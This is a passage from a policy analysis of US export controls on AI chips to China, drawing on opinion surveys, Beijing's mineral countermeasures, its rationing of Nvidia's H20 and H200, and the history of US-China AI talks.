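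In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) asked about a rival's intentions, but they surveyed Americans about China. They studied when people believe that giving in will spare them further pressure, the belief central to the assurance dilemma.

In March 2018 a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans read about a fictional crisis set in 2025 and advised the president on it. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. American experts took this threat to mean harassment of US forces. The survey randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China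 had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam to reopen it.

The table gives the effects in points, adjusted for respondents' age, party, education and other traits. The first two outcomes use a five-point scale and the last a four-point scale. The older graduates are the 296 respondents over 40 with a university degree, whom Cebul and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for policymakers. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

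| Outcome | China stronger: everyone | China stronger: older graduates | China kept its deal: everyone | China kept its deal: older graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance | −0.213* | −0.312 | +0.351* | +0.441* |
| Belief in China's threat | +0.451* | +0.387* | −0.068 | +0.046 |
| Resolve to resist the demand | −0.198* | −0.148 | −0.246* | −0.375* |

Greater power made China's threat more believable but its promise less believable. A reputation for restraint made the promise more believable without weakening the threat, and Cebul and colleagues estimate that it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. These effects are modest compared with the variation among respondents, whose answers about the assurance typically differed by about 1.2 points from what their group and traits would predict. Greater power also helped China overall because it added more to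 the threat's credibility than it took from the promise's, so the experiment doesn't support the simple claim that a powerful state undermines itself by being feared.

Cebul and colleagues apply the argument to the United States, whose overwhelming strength, they write, makes its assurances hard to believe. Applying their results to chip controls requires assuming that Chinese people weigh power and past conduct as Americans do, and that officials weigh them as the public does. It also requires assuming that a lead in computing works like naval superiority, and that a state's record in one field affects whether others believe its promises in another. The biggest difficulty is that the fictional China in their experiment made a demand and offered peace in return, whereas the chip rules come with no demand on the Chinese government.

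These assumptions are easy to make without noticing. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) warns that Americans who try to take China's perspective are prone to egocentric bias, projecting their own way of thinking onto others, and finds that Chinese observers are instead biased towards seeing the other side as an adversary. If so, a good American record might persuade Beijing less than a good Chinese record persuaded the American participants. But if the results carry over, Washington could gain more from visibly keeping its bargains than it loses by being strong. Beijing's complaint in November 2026 that the new chip rule broke an understanding between the presidents would then concern the conduct that matters most.

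### Chinese polls on chips and American aims

The China Pulse survey asked directly about chips. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, report the answers of 2,506 adults questioned between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. A Chinese survey company recruited them from its panel to match the population by age, gender and region. Asked for the best response to continued American restrictions on chip exports, they chose as follows:

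| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict exports of rare earths | 40% |
| Invest more in China's own chip industry | 35% |
| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate directly with the United States | 4% |

Zeller and colleagues suggest that the preference for rare earth restrictions over investment reflects frustration, since restrictions would harm the United States rather than advance China. Respondents may also have favored restrictions because they had just worked. China had used its rare earths as leverage throughout 2025, and the two presidents agreed to a truce in Busan as the survey was starting.

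Respondents did not reject diplomacy, although only 4% favored negotiation. In the same survey, 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement with low tariffs, and another 29% expected large American concessions. Many respondents probably saw retaliation as a way to get a good deal. In a new trade war, 62% wanted China to retaliate even if its own economy suffered.

The same survey found that 73% regarded the United States as a threat to China's national security, and 80% of those agreed that American influence over trade and economics was part of the threat. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, a companion brief, reports a slightly higher figure, 83%, for the American position on Taiwan. Most Chinese people therefore see economic pressure as a security matter, which fits the broad reading of American aims better than the narrow one. But the question covered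 trade as a whole, and someone may feel threatened by a policy without believing its purpose is containment.

Tsinghua University's annual survey comes closer to measuring how the Chinese public sees US intent. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports that respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China's development but still supported economic and trade cooperation with the country. Tsinghua's scholars express both views in their writing as well.

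*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China, commissioned by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. The interviews ran from 25 April to 16 June 2025, so they recorded opinion both before and after 12 May, when the US and Chinese governments announced a deal to lower tariffs.

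| View | Before 12 May | After 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is a friend to China | 13% | 20% |
| China should mainly pursue friendly cooperation with it | 18% | 28% |
| Trade with it strengthens China's national security | 68% | 74% |

Interviewers reached different people before and after the deal and did not assign them to the two groups at random. The survey's margin of error was about four points for the whole sample and is wider for each group. If the groups were about equal in size, sampling error could easily explain the six-point rise on trade but not the ten-point rise in support for cooperation. Opinion of the United States was still better in the later interviews, even though BIS issued guidance against using Huawei's AI chips the day after the deal and Beijing condemned the guidance. The public may have noticed the tariffs more than the guidance.

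All these percentages come from polls in China, where some answers are safer to give than others. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) identifies two long-standing problems, finding representative samples and getting people to say what they believe, and thinks that polls probably exaggerate support for the government. Xi has publicly accused the United States of containment, so a cautious respondent would agree with him, and the polls may overstate belief in the broad reading. Experiments are less vulnerable because caution that affects both groups equally does not change the difference between them. That difference could still be biased if the reminder itself hints at the patriotic answer.

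### Criticism moves opinion less than action

Gueorguiev concludes in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that hawkishness in the Chinese public reflects internal factors more than external pressure. This seems to conflict with the tariff experiments. Hawkishness here means pessimism about cooperation rather than dislike of the United States. Gueorguiev surveyed about 3,000 Chinese internet users in April 2021 and about 2,500 that autumn. In April, 72% called relations competitive but manageable, and 14% thought the two countries were destined for conflict.

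Gueorguiev also asked respondents why Western governments criticise China. In both surveys, nearly 60% chose fear of China's rise and 25% a desire to contain China, while only 2% believed the critics wanted a more liberal China. Before answering, respondents had read about Western criticism of China's human rights record, criticism of its economic policies, or a mixture of criticism and praise. The human rights version led more people to say the West misunderstood China, but the version they read had little effect on their views of the relationship.

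The evidence for internal factors is mostly correlational. People who were more satisfied with the Chinese government were less hawkish, perhaps because they trusted it to handle the United States. Gueorguiev showed respondents phrases from Xi's speeches, but these had no measurable effect on hawkishness either. The experiments therefore show that a sentence of rhetoric from either side changes little, not that domestic influences outweigh foreign ones.

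Steinberg and Tan reminded people of what the United States had done, while Gueorguiev reminded them of what Western governments had said. The reminders of actions moved opinion more, as one would expect, since statements that are easy to make reveal little about intent. The studies also measured different outcomes, because a person can want higher tariffs and still expect diplomacy to work.

Gueorguiev's surveys also come closest to testing whether the broad reading discourages cooperation. About 87% of respondents in each survey thought it possibly or definitely worth listening to arguments for future cooperation on subjects such as trade, climate change and denuclearisation. In the April survey, those who attributed Western criticism to a desire for containment scored only 0.05 points lower on this four-point scale than those who attributed it to fear of China's rise. This is a correlation,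 and both groups attributed an unfriendly motive to the West, but the result gives no sign that belief in containment makes people unwilling to listen to such arguments.

In the conclusion, Gueorguiev predicts that sanctions with precise targets and a fixed duration would provoke less backlash than sanctions that look like an attempt to undermine China's economy. This distinction is close to the one between the narrow and broad readings. Neither survey varied the scope or duration of a sanction, so the prediction remains untested.

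### American opinion on selling chips

American voters can make it easier or harder for a president to relax the controls. YouGov questioned 1,000 registered voters for the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026) from 1 to 5 May 2026, just before Trump's visit to Beijing. Of these, 58% wanted to prohibit any sale of AI chips to China, 33% would allow sales of only less advanced chips, and 9% would allow sales of the most advanced. American Compass, a conservative think tank, campaigns for a complete ban. The survey question included arguments for both sides but stated that the United States was far ahead, and it offered no "don't know" option.

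An earlier poll that allowed a neutral answer found much softer opinions. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports that, of 1,000 adults surveyed from 9 to 15 April 2025, 40% approved of restricting China's access to critical technologies such as AI, 17% disapproved and 44% did neither. Many Americans evidently have no firm view until a pollster asks them to choose. Verasight's *U.S. tech sanctions are not working or counterproductive for two-thirds of Americans* reports that 65% of the same sample thought export controls failed to stop the targeted firms from developing dual-use technology or even spurred them on.

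Many Americans who favour a ban on chip sales still want more economic cooperation with China. In the American Compass survey, 66% hoped Trump would seek a deal to increase economic cooperation, and only 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies. Even among those who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales, 55% wanted such a deal. Respondents who opposed some or all sales most often chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government as their reason, ahead of keeping the biggest possible lead. Beijing would be wrong to infer from public support for a chip ban that Americans want to hold back China's whole economy.

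### An experiment that would test Beijing's reading

No published experiment appears to test how Chinese decision-makers interpret the chip controls. The studies in China surveyed the public, mostly about trade. The study that measured belief in assurances surveyed Americans, and its questions were about islands.

Public opinion still has some influence on Chinese policy. Steinberg and Tan point out that Beijing invited public comment on its response to Trump's tariffs in 2018 and then cited public support when it retaliated. But the government also shapes that opinion. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of work by the political scientist Kai Quek, an experiment during the trade war found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting it as a win. When Washington also presented the outcome as a win, Beijing's framing could lose its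 effect, even if the United States was the one backing down.

Leaders also decide in groups. In a large experiment, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and revised their estimates less after receiving new information. A committee in Beijing may therefore be harder to persuade with a costly signal than the individual respondents in these surveys.

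A better experiment would recruit serving or recently retired Chinese officials, military officers and advisers. Each participant would first divide 100 points among the narrow, broad and transactional readings. They would then read about a new American chip rule, with its details varied at random:

- **Scope:** the rule covers every buyer in China, or only military and security bodies.
- **Exit:** the rule ends if inspectors confirm that chips stay in civilian use, or it has no end.
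- **Record:** Washington kept its last bargain on chips, or tightened the rules soon afterwards.

Every version would deny China the same number of advanced chips. Otherwise, participants might object more to the country-wide rule because it did more damage, and the researchers could not tell whether they were judging intent or harm. Participants would then divide the 100 points again and say whether they expected compliance to end the rule and whether they would recommend a hotline, joint testing of AI models or a limit on compute checked by inspection.

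The shift in points would show how strongly each feature affects beliefs about American aims. Researchers could also ask participants how likely a government with narrow aims would be to ban chips for a whole country, a number that had to be made up for the earlier worked example. The recommendations would show whether participants who change their beliefs also favor different policies, which existing studies barely address.

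A sample of about 200 people would be enough if individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 25 points and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% level. Each side of a comparison would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 10)² = 98 people. The same 200 could be used to test all three features, because each person reads one version of each. Half could discuss the case in small groups before answering, to test whether Kertzer's result holds, but that would require more people.

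Getting honest answers from 200 Chinese officials would be far harder than working out the right sample size. Researchers could ask participants what their colleagues would conclude, which is safer to answer than a question about their own views. They could also survey scholars and retired officials who attend Track II meetings, but people who choose to meet Americans are probably more willing than most to believe them. Researchers studying past American leaders can also use archives. *The Damocles Delusion* checks experimental findings on threat perception against internal government documents from the Cold War, but Beijing is unlikely to open its own files on the chip controls for decades.

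## What Beijing has done in response

Outsiders can see Beijing's spending, its export bans and what its customs officers let in. These actions are better evidence of its beliefs than a spokesperson's protest because Beijing gives up money, customers or computing power to take them. They are still ambiguous, since a government can have several reasons for making the same sacrifice.

### A drive older than the controls

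China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. In June 2014 its cabinet issued guidelines for building up the industry, and that autumn the government set up a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, to finance the effort. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, set a goal of producing 70% of core components and materials at home within ten years. Supporters of the controls conclude that China would have pursued self-reliance whatever Washington did.

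The Big Fund partly bears them out.

| Phase | Year | Capital | Increase on the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 47% |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 69% |

The government launched a new phase of the fund every five years, both before and after the controls, so the third phase would probably have come anyway. Its size is more suggestive of a response to the controls. Between the first phase and the second, in 2019, China's economy grew by about half and the fund roughly kept pace. Between the second and the third, the economy grew by somewhat more than a third and the fund grew nearly twice as fast as the economy.

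October 2022 is also a poor dividing line because earlier US controls had already targeted Chinese companies. The United States briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and extended its licensing requirements to foreign-made chips for Huawei in May 2020. Some of the spending that looks independent of the 2022 controls may have been a response to these earlier measures.

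Private companies changed more than state spending did. After eight years of industrial policy, Chinese internet companies still preferred American AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Huang had reason to exaggerate the loss because he was campaigning to sell more chips, and Beijing's own import curbs caused part of it. But the earlier 95% share shows how little the drive for self-reliance had changed what the most important customers bought.

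A company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Chinese chips or to help their makers find faults in them. Once Washington could cut off the supply at any time, the company had a commercial reason to use Chinese chips, as the state had long asked. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers the willing customers that subsidies had largely failed to attract.

Chinese factories also hurried to buy foreign tools. Their spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to about $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Part of this spending went to ordinary expansion in older types of chip that the controls did not cover. Some went to stockpiling by factories that must have expected to lose access to tools they could still lawfully buy. Those buyers evidently did not trust Jake Sullivan's promise to restrict only a "small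 yard" of technologies, and they were right, since BIS restricted more equipment in December 2024.

### Minerals as a reply

Beijing's first responses to the chip rules were modest. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 it barred the American memory maker Micron from supplying critical infrastructure. It then turned to minerals. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, used in radar and fast electronics, and much of its germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre.

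| American or allied measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes controls on chipmaking tools | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: BIS revises the chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite |
| 2 December 2024: BIS restricts memory and more tools | 3 December 2024: near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States |
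| 2 April 2025: Trump announces worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths |

The gaps of one to three days leave little doubt that Beijing was retaliating. On 9 December 2024 it also reopened a merger case against Nvidia. China's market regulator had approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (Kumar, 2026) points out that the American controls had made that condition impossible to meet, and that Beijing then based its case on the breach.

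Retaliation is weak evidence that Beijing believes the United States is trying to contain it, because Beijing also retaliates in disputes unrelated to containment. Kumar, writing for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that China put duties of up to 218% on Australian wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. He argues that such pressure reflects the character of the Chinese state as well as its response to the United States, and that Beijing sometimes wants to deny others a capability rather than change their policy. The part of the December 2024 ban that forbade exports to American military users looks like an attempt to deny a capability.

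Beijing's choice of countermeasures is more informative than its decision to retaliate. Its early mineral controls did not get Washington to ease restrictions on chips. The rare earth licensing rules of April 2025 were a response to tariffs, but they did enough damage that Washington began discussing chips and magnets together. Beijing could conclude that at least some American controls were negotiable.

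### From Madrid to Busan

Cui Fan, a professor of trade law at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave the fullest Chinese account of what happened next in an October 2025 post on his personal blog. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* is a translation of that post. Cui advises the commerce ministry and defends its conduct throughout, but he wrote for Chinese readers and concedes several points that a spokesperson would not.

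Cui Fan's account begins with the tariff truce that Washington and Beijing announced in Geneva on 12 May 2025. The next day BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's chips, and separately warned companies about using American chips to train or run Chinese AI models. Later that month Washington blocked sales of ethane, chip design software and aircraft parts. It did so because it thought China was releasing rare earths too slowly, according to foreign press reports that Cui Fan cites. Negotiators restored the truce in London in June, and Cui Fan thinks this was probably the first time Washington had conceded anything on its export controls in negotiations.

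The autumn followed the same pattern:

- **12–13 September:** The United States added 23 Chinese companies to the Entity List, 13 of them in the chip industry. China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips and an inquiry into discrimination against its own chip industry.
- **14–15 September:** Negotiators met in Madrid and reached a framework agreement on the video app TikTok.
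- **16–25 September:** The United States listed 11 more Chinese organisations. China put export controls on three American ones and blacklisted three others.
- **29 September:** BIS announced the affiliates rule. Any company at least half owned by listed organisations would automatically face the same restrictions as its owners.
- **8 October:** The United States listed 16 more Chinese organisations.
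- **9 October:** China issued seven announcements, most of them on rare earths, batteries and other materials.

The affiliates rule stopped listed companies from trading through subsidiaries with different names, a problem Gina Raimondo had called whack-a-mole. It also extended the restrictions from about 1,100 organisations in mainland China to many thousands. Cui Fan reports that some American companies suspended transactions because they could not tell whether their trading partners were affected.

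In response, Beijing copied the 50% test and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods that foreigners made outside China. If listed Chinese rare earth materials made up 0.1% or more of the value of certain foreign products ($1 in a $1,000 component), the maker would need a Chinese licence to sell them abroad.

American officials said the move came "out of the blue" and accused China of escalating. One told the Financial Times that Beijing could not have drafted such complex rules in two weeks, so the affiliates rule must have been an excuse. Cui Fan largely agrees that the rules took longer than that to prepare. The Communist Party called for laws that apply abroad in 2019, and regulations that took effect in December 2024 gave the commerce ministry the power it used ten months later. But long preparation shows only that Beijing wanted to have this power. The United States has had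 similar powers for decades, and Cui Fan finds it strange that anyone there was surprised.

The two sides measured proportionality differently. Cui Fan compares the number of targets. China's control list had 82 names, against more than 1,100 on the American one, so the same 50% test caught far fewer companies. Rush Doshi, of the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, looked at the goods covered. In his view, an American equivalent would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of a chip made with American technology. By that measure, China had escalated. Cui Fan replies that civilian buyers in the United States could still apply for licences on the same terms as anyone else, whereas American rules single China out. He is right about the text, but the rule would still have given Beijing a say over factories in dozens of countries not involved in the dispute.

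The two governments also had different ideas of what the talks had settled. Beijing saw the Madrid talks as a repeat of Geneva, with new US restrictions following almost immediately after an agreement. Cui Fan counts about 20 restrictions between Madrid and 9 October. He suggests that issuing restrictions on China had become so routine for US officials that they did not connect the affiliates rule with the talks, and therefore saw China's response as unprovoked.

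Cui Fan leaves open whether the two sides ever had an understanding, formal or informal, against new measures during negotiations. Chinese officials said they had warned Washington in the days before 9 October through a channel for export control issues, while the US Trade Representative said the measures were a surprise. Cui believes both accounts, which could both be true if American departments were not sharing information. If he is right, Beijing may have read a lack of coordination in Washington as bad faith.

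After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, the United States suspended its newest restriction, the affiliates rule, for a year, and China did the same with its October controls. American officials had justified the affiliates rule as closing a loophole in national security controls. By agreeing within six weeks to suspend it in exchange for relief from China's controls, they gave Beijing another reason to think that pressure works.

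### Where the suspended measures stand

Both governments renewed their suspensions on 9 November 2026, but only for two months.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and related technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
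| China's December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and the matching Chinese date from AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that exporters must still apply for a licence to supply those entities. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the seven rare earths in the last row include dysprosium and terbium, which strengthen the magnets in electric cars and missiles. The controls on these seven metals are Beijing's most useful source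 of leverage, and it has kept them throughout the truce.

BIS tested the truce a week after the renewal by announcing its rule on overseas data centres. Unusually, BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which made it harder for Beijing to dismiss it as the work of hardliners at the US Commerce Department. China's commerce ministry asked the United States to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures if it insisted on "going its own way", Global Times reported.

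Beijing did not retaliate on minerals, at least. The suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November, but the ministry extended it by two months, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Letting it lapse would have been the easiest reply, and the closest to what China had done in December 2024. This restraint is more informative than the protest, because a government convinced that Washington would tighten the controls whatever China did would have had less reason to hold back. Beijing apparently still thought it could gain from the truce, or feared losing the suspension of the affiliates rule.

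### Turning down the H20

In the weeks after Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, asked large internet companies why they needed the H20 when Chinese chips were available, and discouraged its use, especially in government work.

Cui Fan noticed the change at the time. He thinks Beijing hoped in early summer that Washington would ease its restrictions, then between July and August turned its attention to whether foreign chips were secure and how to protect Chinese manufacturers. He describes several events from those weeks that could have caused the shift. Members of Congress opposed the sales. A bill before both houses would have required exported chips to carry tracking systems within 180 days and, in his description, a remote shutdown feature within a year. The American government arranged to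 take 15% of the revenue, which Cui Fan calls an export tax that Chinese buyers would end up paying.

On 25 August Representative John Moolenaar, a leading critic of chip sales, proposed what he called a rolling technical threshold. The United States would let China buy only chips slightly better than the best it could make, and would keep China's total computing power below 10% of America's. He wanted to take customers from Chinese chipmakers without letting China catch up. Moolenaar was speaking for himself, but Howard Lutnick, a cabinet member, had described a similar aim when he talked about addicting Chinese developers to American technology. Chinese officials could reasonably have seen the H20 as part of such a plan.

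Because the H20 was poorly suited to training, refusing it was also a cheap way for Beijing to show displeasure.

### The slow arrival of the H200

The H200, which BIS opened to licensing in January 2026, was a harder test because it was far more powerful. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the easing to the Busan summit, where Trump said the leaders had discussed China's purchases of American chips. By May, Washington had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com.

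For months, hardly any H200 chips reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in mid-July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Tom's Hardware blames Beijing, which required the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, to approve every purchase. Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly built for Chinese customers.

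Deliveries began in the summer. In August the Financial Times, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, about a tenth of the 100,000 each could buy under its American licence. Chinese regulators wanted most of the remainder kept off the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run so many. Nvidia still left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

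A month later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips. But Nvidia has since reported selling China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in late October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

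The two deliveries reported in August cannot account for that sum, since their 20,000 chips would have had to cost $120,000 each. At a more plausible $30,000 each, the revenue would represent about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the roughly 880,000 that BIS had authorised by May. This estimate is rough because the revenue may include other products and the authorisations included AMD's chips. China supplied only about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the same quarter.

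On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt a day after BIS released its new rule and days after Huang resigned amid an investigation into chip smuggling. Beijing had rationed the H200 from January to the autumn, but Nvidia made the decision to stop shipments, so the halt is not evidence of a Chinese refusal. It may not last, because Nvidia reinstated Huang later in the month and he has long argued against giving up the Chinese market.

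### Why ration a chip that companies want?

The licence terms are the least convincing explanation. The US government's 25% share raises the cost, and the chips have to travel through the United States so that the government can collect it, but applicants had asked for far more chips than BIS authorised. If the terms had put buyers off, Beijing would not have needed a planning agency and customs officers to stop them.

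Security worries explain more of Beijing's response. Chinese officials could easily suspect tampering in a chip that passes through an American laboratory on its way to China, and the tracking bill in Congress would make that suspicion reasonable. But Beijing probably would not have let ByteDance and Tencent install 20,000 H200s on the mainland if it thought the chip was compromised. It may fear tampering in government and military systems but worry much less about a video app.

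Beijing might also have been holding back purchases to get Washington to offer better chips or looser controls on chipmaking tools. The US Trade Representative said that chip controls did not come up when the presidents met in May 2026, which makes this explanation less likely, because a buyer who boycotts a product to get a better offer usually tells the seller. But that is only the US account, and Chinese negotiators may have raised the subject elsewhere.

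The details of Beijing's response best fit a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers. Beijing let in enough H200s to help its leading AI developers with work that domestic chips handled badly, but kept out the hundreds of thousands that would have displaced sales by Huawei and its domestic rivals. The anti-dumping case of September 2025 also fits this explanation, because it concerned simple analogue chips that have little to do with AI or espionage.

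Fear of dependence would produce nearly the same conduct as industrial protection, so the two motives are hard to separate. A government would ration imports whether it wanted a domestic industry for the profits or as insurance against the next American ban. The distinction matters because only the insurance motive depends on what Beijing believes about the United States. China tightened its restrictions in the weeks when American officials and legislators were talking about addiction and rolling thresholds, which suggests that fear of dependence played some part. But the industrial case for protection had existed since 2014 and did not depend on Lutnick's remarks.

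China had sources of American computing power besides licensed sales. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until the November 2026 rule restricted this, and smugglers also supplied chips. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Beijing therefore gave up less than it appeared to by refusing licensed sales, so the refusal is a weaker signal of its determination than one would infer from the headline numbers.

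### When a concession does not reassure

In the earlier example, an analyst took a relaxed rule as evidence against the broad reading. The analyst assumed there was only a 0.1 probability that a government bent on containment would relax a rule, and this episode shows that this assumption is weak.

Lutnick and Moolenaar described a way of holding China back by selling to it. An analyst who takes them seriously might put the probability at 0.6 instead. With the other two figures unchanged, at 0.3 for narrow aims and 0.8 for transactional ones, the result is:

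| Reading | Before the relaxation | After, if containment means withholding chips | After, if containment can also mean selling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| Broad | 33% | 8% | 35% |
| Transactional | 33% | 67% | 47% |

The concession has left Beijing slightly more convinced that Washington wants to contain China. Tightening and loosening the controls both look to Beijing like ways to hold China back, so Washington can no longer improve its reputation by raising or lowering the performance threshold.

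Some concessions would still be informative, because a government that wanted China to stay dependent would not make them. The clearest example would be relaxing the controls on chipmaking tools, which would help China replace American chips rather than buy more of them. Washington is unlikely to offer this even if its aims are narrow, because factories using those tools could also supply the Chinese military.

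Cui Fan suggests an easier step borrowed from trade negotiations, a standstill in which neither side introduces new restrictions before or during talks. He would add a gradual rollback of existing barriers and, after an agreement, a ban on reversing what the two sides had achieved. A standstill would give China no chips and leave every existing control in place, but it would settle in advance whether a new rule issued during talks breaks a promise, a question left unanswered in September 2025.

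## Official AI talks before and after changes in the controls

The record of official talks provides a rough natural experiment on whether chip restrictions convince Beijing that talking to Washington about AI is pointless. The two governments have been in contact about AI since November 2023, and BIS has tightened and relaxed the controls several times since then. If each new restriction had that effect, the talks should have stopped or become less substantive whenever BIS tightened the rules.

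| Contact | Chip controls in the weeks around it | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco summit, 15 November 2023 | Tightened on 17 October, in force on 17 November | Agreement to hold government talks |
| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | No new rule, but Washington revoked some licences to supply Huawei a week earlier | Exchange of views; no joint statement and no date for a second round |
| Lima summit, 16 November 2024 | Tightened on 2 December | Both leaders affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
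| 2025 | Tightened in January, April and September; partly relaxed in May, July and November | No official AI dialogue |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Relaxed in January | Agreement to open an AI dialogue |
| Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026 | No new chip rule for China since January | Dialogue formally established; channel for reporting AI incidents agreed |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November 2026 | Tightened on 16 November, in force on the day of the meeting | "Minimum guardrails", left undefined |

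### San Francisco and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco two days before the second large round of chip controls took effect. BIS had published the controls in the Federal Register three weeks before the meeting. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) that the press already expected more updates at least once a year. Xi complained about the controls at the meeting but still agreed to government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks before the summit, China and the United States had both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

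Diplomats took six months to arrange the talks. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Bangkok to hold them in the spring, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. A week earlier Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and on the day of the talks Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

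Two technology specialists led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with officials from agencies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry. Beijing had thus chosen a specialist in American relations to lead a delegation that included AI regulators.

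The two governments published separate summaries, known as readouts.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Risks | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| International rules | Build global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should be the main channel |
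| Chip controls | Not mentioned | Stern objection to American restrictions and suppression in AI |
| Next steps | Keep communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Chips came up in Geneva, but the readouts do not show that they dominated the meeting. The Chinese summary gave them one sentence near the end, after China's views on governance. American officials had told reporters beforehand that their technology protection policies were not up for negotiation, so Yang could object to the controls but not bargain over them. Neither government disclosed how long the delegations spent on each subject.

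The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI as pointedly as China complained about chips, and either complaint could have discouraged another meeting. In August 2024 the Chinese account of a meeting between Sullivan and Wang mentioned a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", but it did not take place before Biden left office.

The two countries cooperated on AI at the United Nations that year. In March, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. Neither resolution was binding, and each government could support the other's without revealing anything about its own systems or giving up any chips.

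### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi made the most specific AI commitment in the record. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ..." and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government included the commitment in its own written account of the meeting.

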